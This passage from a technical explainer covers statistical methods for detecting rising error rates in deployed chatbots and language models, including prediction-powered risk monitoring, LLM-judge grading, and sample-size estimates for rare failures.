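A classifier gives each class a probability, and these add up to 1. The closest equivalent for a free-text reply is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product depends mostly on the reply's length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a reply of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.36 and one of 200 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004.

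Averaging token probabilities (geometrically) removes the effect of length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the "30" in a 200-token reply about returns had a probability of 0.5, the average would fall only from 0.950 to 0.947. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model could put all its probability on a 30-day return period and still divide it between "You have 30 days" and "We accept returns for 30 days".

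Another option is to generate several replies to the same prompt and measure how often they mean the same thing. This is similar to D3M's disagreement rate, but it needs another model to compare meanings. The method gives low confidence for a request to write a story, where many different replies could be good, and high confidence for an outdated fact that the model repeats every time.

If a long reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 60 percent. Before a team can estimate an error rate, it has to decide whether one wrong detail makes the whole reply an error.

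The most practical approach is probably to use the grading view. A team can collect graded replies, train a model to predict whether a reply will get a bad grade, and apply ATC or the suitability filter to that model's predictions. Pouget and colleagues allow any signal that predicts correctness, so an LLM judge's score could be one. But there is little evidence for this approach. ATC and the suitability filter have results on classifying reviews and comments, D3M and the error predictor have results on images and tables, and none of these experiments covered long replies.

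### Adding a few human grades

New human labels can correct the errors of automatic grading even when nobody knows how the shift has changed those errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference at every step of a monitoring process. By default, each step has one case with a human label and 15 without. A second model answers all 16 questions, and the method provisionally counts the deployed model's answer as wrong if the two answers differ. It then applies the formula given earlier, in which the human labels correct these provisional verdicts and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the verdicts.

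Suppose λ is 1 and the machine marks 12 percent of the unlabelled replies as wrong. On the labelled replies, it marks 14 percent as wrong and people mark 9 percent. The machine's figure is 5 points too high there, so subtracting 5 from 12 gives a corrected estimate of 7 percent. A single step has too few labels for a useful estimate, so the method averages the estimates over all steps so far.

With n labelled and N unlabelled cases in each step, the value of λ that gives the least noisy estimate is

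λ = Cov(human, machine) / [(1 + n/N) Var(machine)]

where "human" and "machine" are the two verdicts on the same reply. Zhang and colleagues recalculate λ from the previous 60 steps. If the machine's verdicts have nothing to do with the human ones, λ goes to zero and the method uses the labels alone.

The method subtracts a margin from the running average to get a lower bound that holds at every step at once. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a chosen tolerance. With the default settings, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 25 percent, regardless of how long the monitor runs or how good the machine's verdicts are.

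Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on Qwen2-VL-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using questions from five benchmarks on general knowledge, medicine and common sense. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the running error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, or about step 530 when it used only the human labels. The false alarm rate stayed below its 15 percent target at every step in runs without a harmful shift.

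A better second model shortened the delay. The alarm came at step 509 on average with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Compared with human labels alone, GPT-4.1 cut the delay after step 280 by about a third. Adjusting λ also helped, as the alarms came later with λ fixed at 1, at steps 528 and 461 respectively.

In a separate test on increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no new labels raised no alarm in the period studied.

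The question-answering test was easier than real monitoring. The deployed model was small, and the shift was artificial because the harder questions were ones that a larger Qwen model had got wrong. The questions also had a fixed set of possible answers, so nobody had to judge whether a long reply was good enough.

The running average makes the monitor slow to react after a long good period. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent for 1,000 steps and then rises to 8 percent, with a tolerance of 1 point. The running average takes 500 steps after the rise to pass 6 percent, even ignoring noise. After 10,000 good steps, it would take 5,000. Restarting the average every month would limit this delay, although each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

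### How many graded conversations are enough?

Suppose a team wants to notice a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it and a 5 percent false alarm rate. For a single comparison between two periods, the number of graded conversations needed from each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] / 0.03²

or about 1,060. (The 7.85 comes from the chosen detection and false alarm rates.) If the team already knows the old rate precisely from years of grading, about 480 new conversations are enough. A monitor that checks continuously needs more, because its bounds have to hold at every step.

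Machine grades reduce these numbers. It follows from the variance formula of Zhang and colleagues that, with plenty of ungraded traffic and the best λ, the number of human grades shrinks by a factor of

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts. A judge that catches 90 percent of bad replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones reduces the 1,060 to about 560. A judge that catches only 20 percent and wrongly flags 2 percent saves about 6 percent of the grading, which may not be worth the trouble.

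A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations is far harder to monitor. The team would have to grade about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.6 in 10,000, the same 60 percent relative increase as the rise from 5 to 8 percent, would take about 570,000 graded conversations from each period. At three minutes per conversation, that is about 28,000 hours of reading per period.

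Even a very good judge barely reduces this number. If it catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, most of its flags are still wrong, and ρ² is only about 0.07, which would reduce the team's grading by about 7 percent.

Such a judge is much better used to select conversations for people to review. A million conversations contain about 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 good conversations, so reviewers can find 90 failures by reading fewer than 1,100 conversations. A random sample of that size would probably contain none.

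But then the team depends on the judge's catch rate, and checking for a fall in it takes a lot of work when failures are this rare. If the judge catches only 45 of the 100, the other 55 are among almost a million unflagged conversations, and reviewers would have to read about 54,000 of those to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. Testing the judge on examples of the failure written by people takes less work, though real failures may look different.

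### Choosing a method for a chatbot

The next table compares the methods on four problems that a chatbot's operator is likely to face.

| Method | Free text | Labels that arrive late | Rare failures | A judge or error predictor affected by the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample tests | Suitable, with good embeddings | No effect | Usually missed | Not used |
| ATC and suitability filter | Need a model that predicts grades | No effect, since they use old labels | Usually missed | Wrong estimate, with no warning |
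| Error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues | Needs graded replies to learn from | No effect, since it uses old labels | Usually missed | False alarms or missed errors |
| D3M | Needs a way to compare the meaning of replies | No effect | Usually missed | Not used, but versions of a model can share errors |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | Suitable, if people can grade the replies | Alarm also comes late | Needs a very large number of labels | Still unbiased, but slower |

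All the methods except prediction-powered monitoring miss a pure concept shift, such as a new return policy that customers don't mention. Prediction-powered monitoring can detect it if the people who grade the replies know about the new policy.

The human grades must come from a random sample of current traffic. If the team grades only conversations in which the customer complained, the human-graded error rate will be far too high and the correction will be wrong. Old grades can't replace new ones, because the shift may have changed how often the machine is wrong.

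When people can grade only at intervals, Zhang and colleagues fill the gaps with an estimate that uses no labels. This worked in their image test, but during the gaps it again relies on an assumption about how well the model's signals track errors. For a chatbot, it may be better to grade a few random conversations every day than several hundred at the end of each quarter. The team can also run two-sample tests to show when a new kind of prompt deserves extra grading. It should then grade those extra conversations as a separate group, or weight them by their share of the traffic, so that they don't distort the overall error rate.
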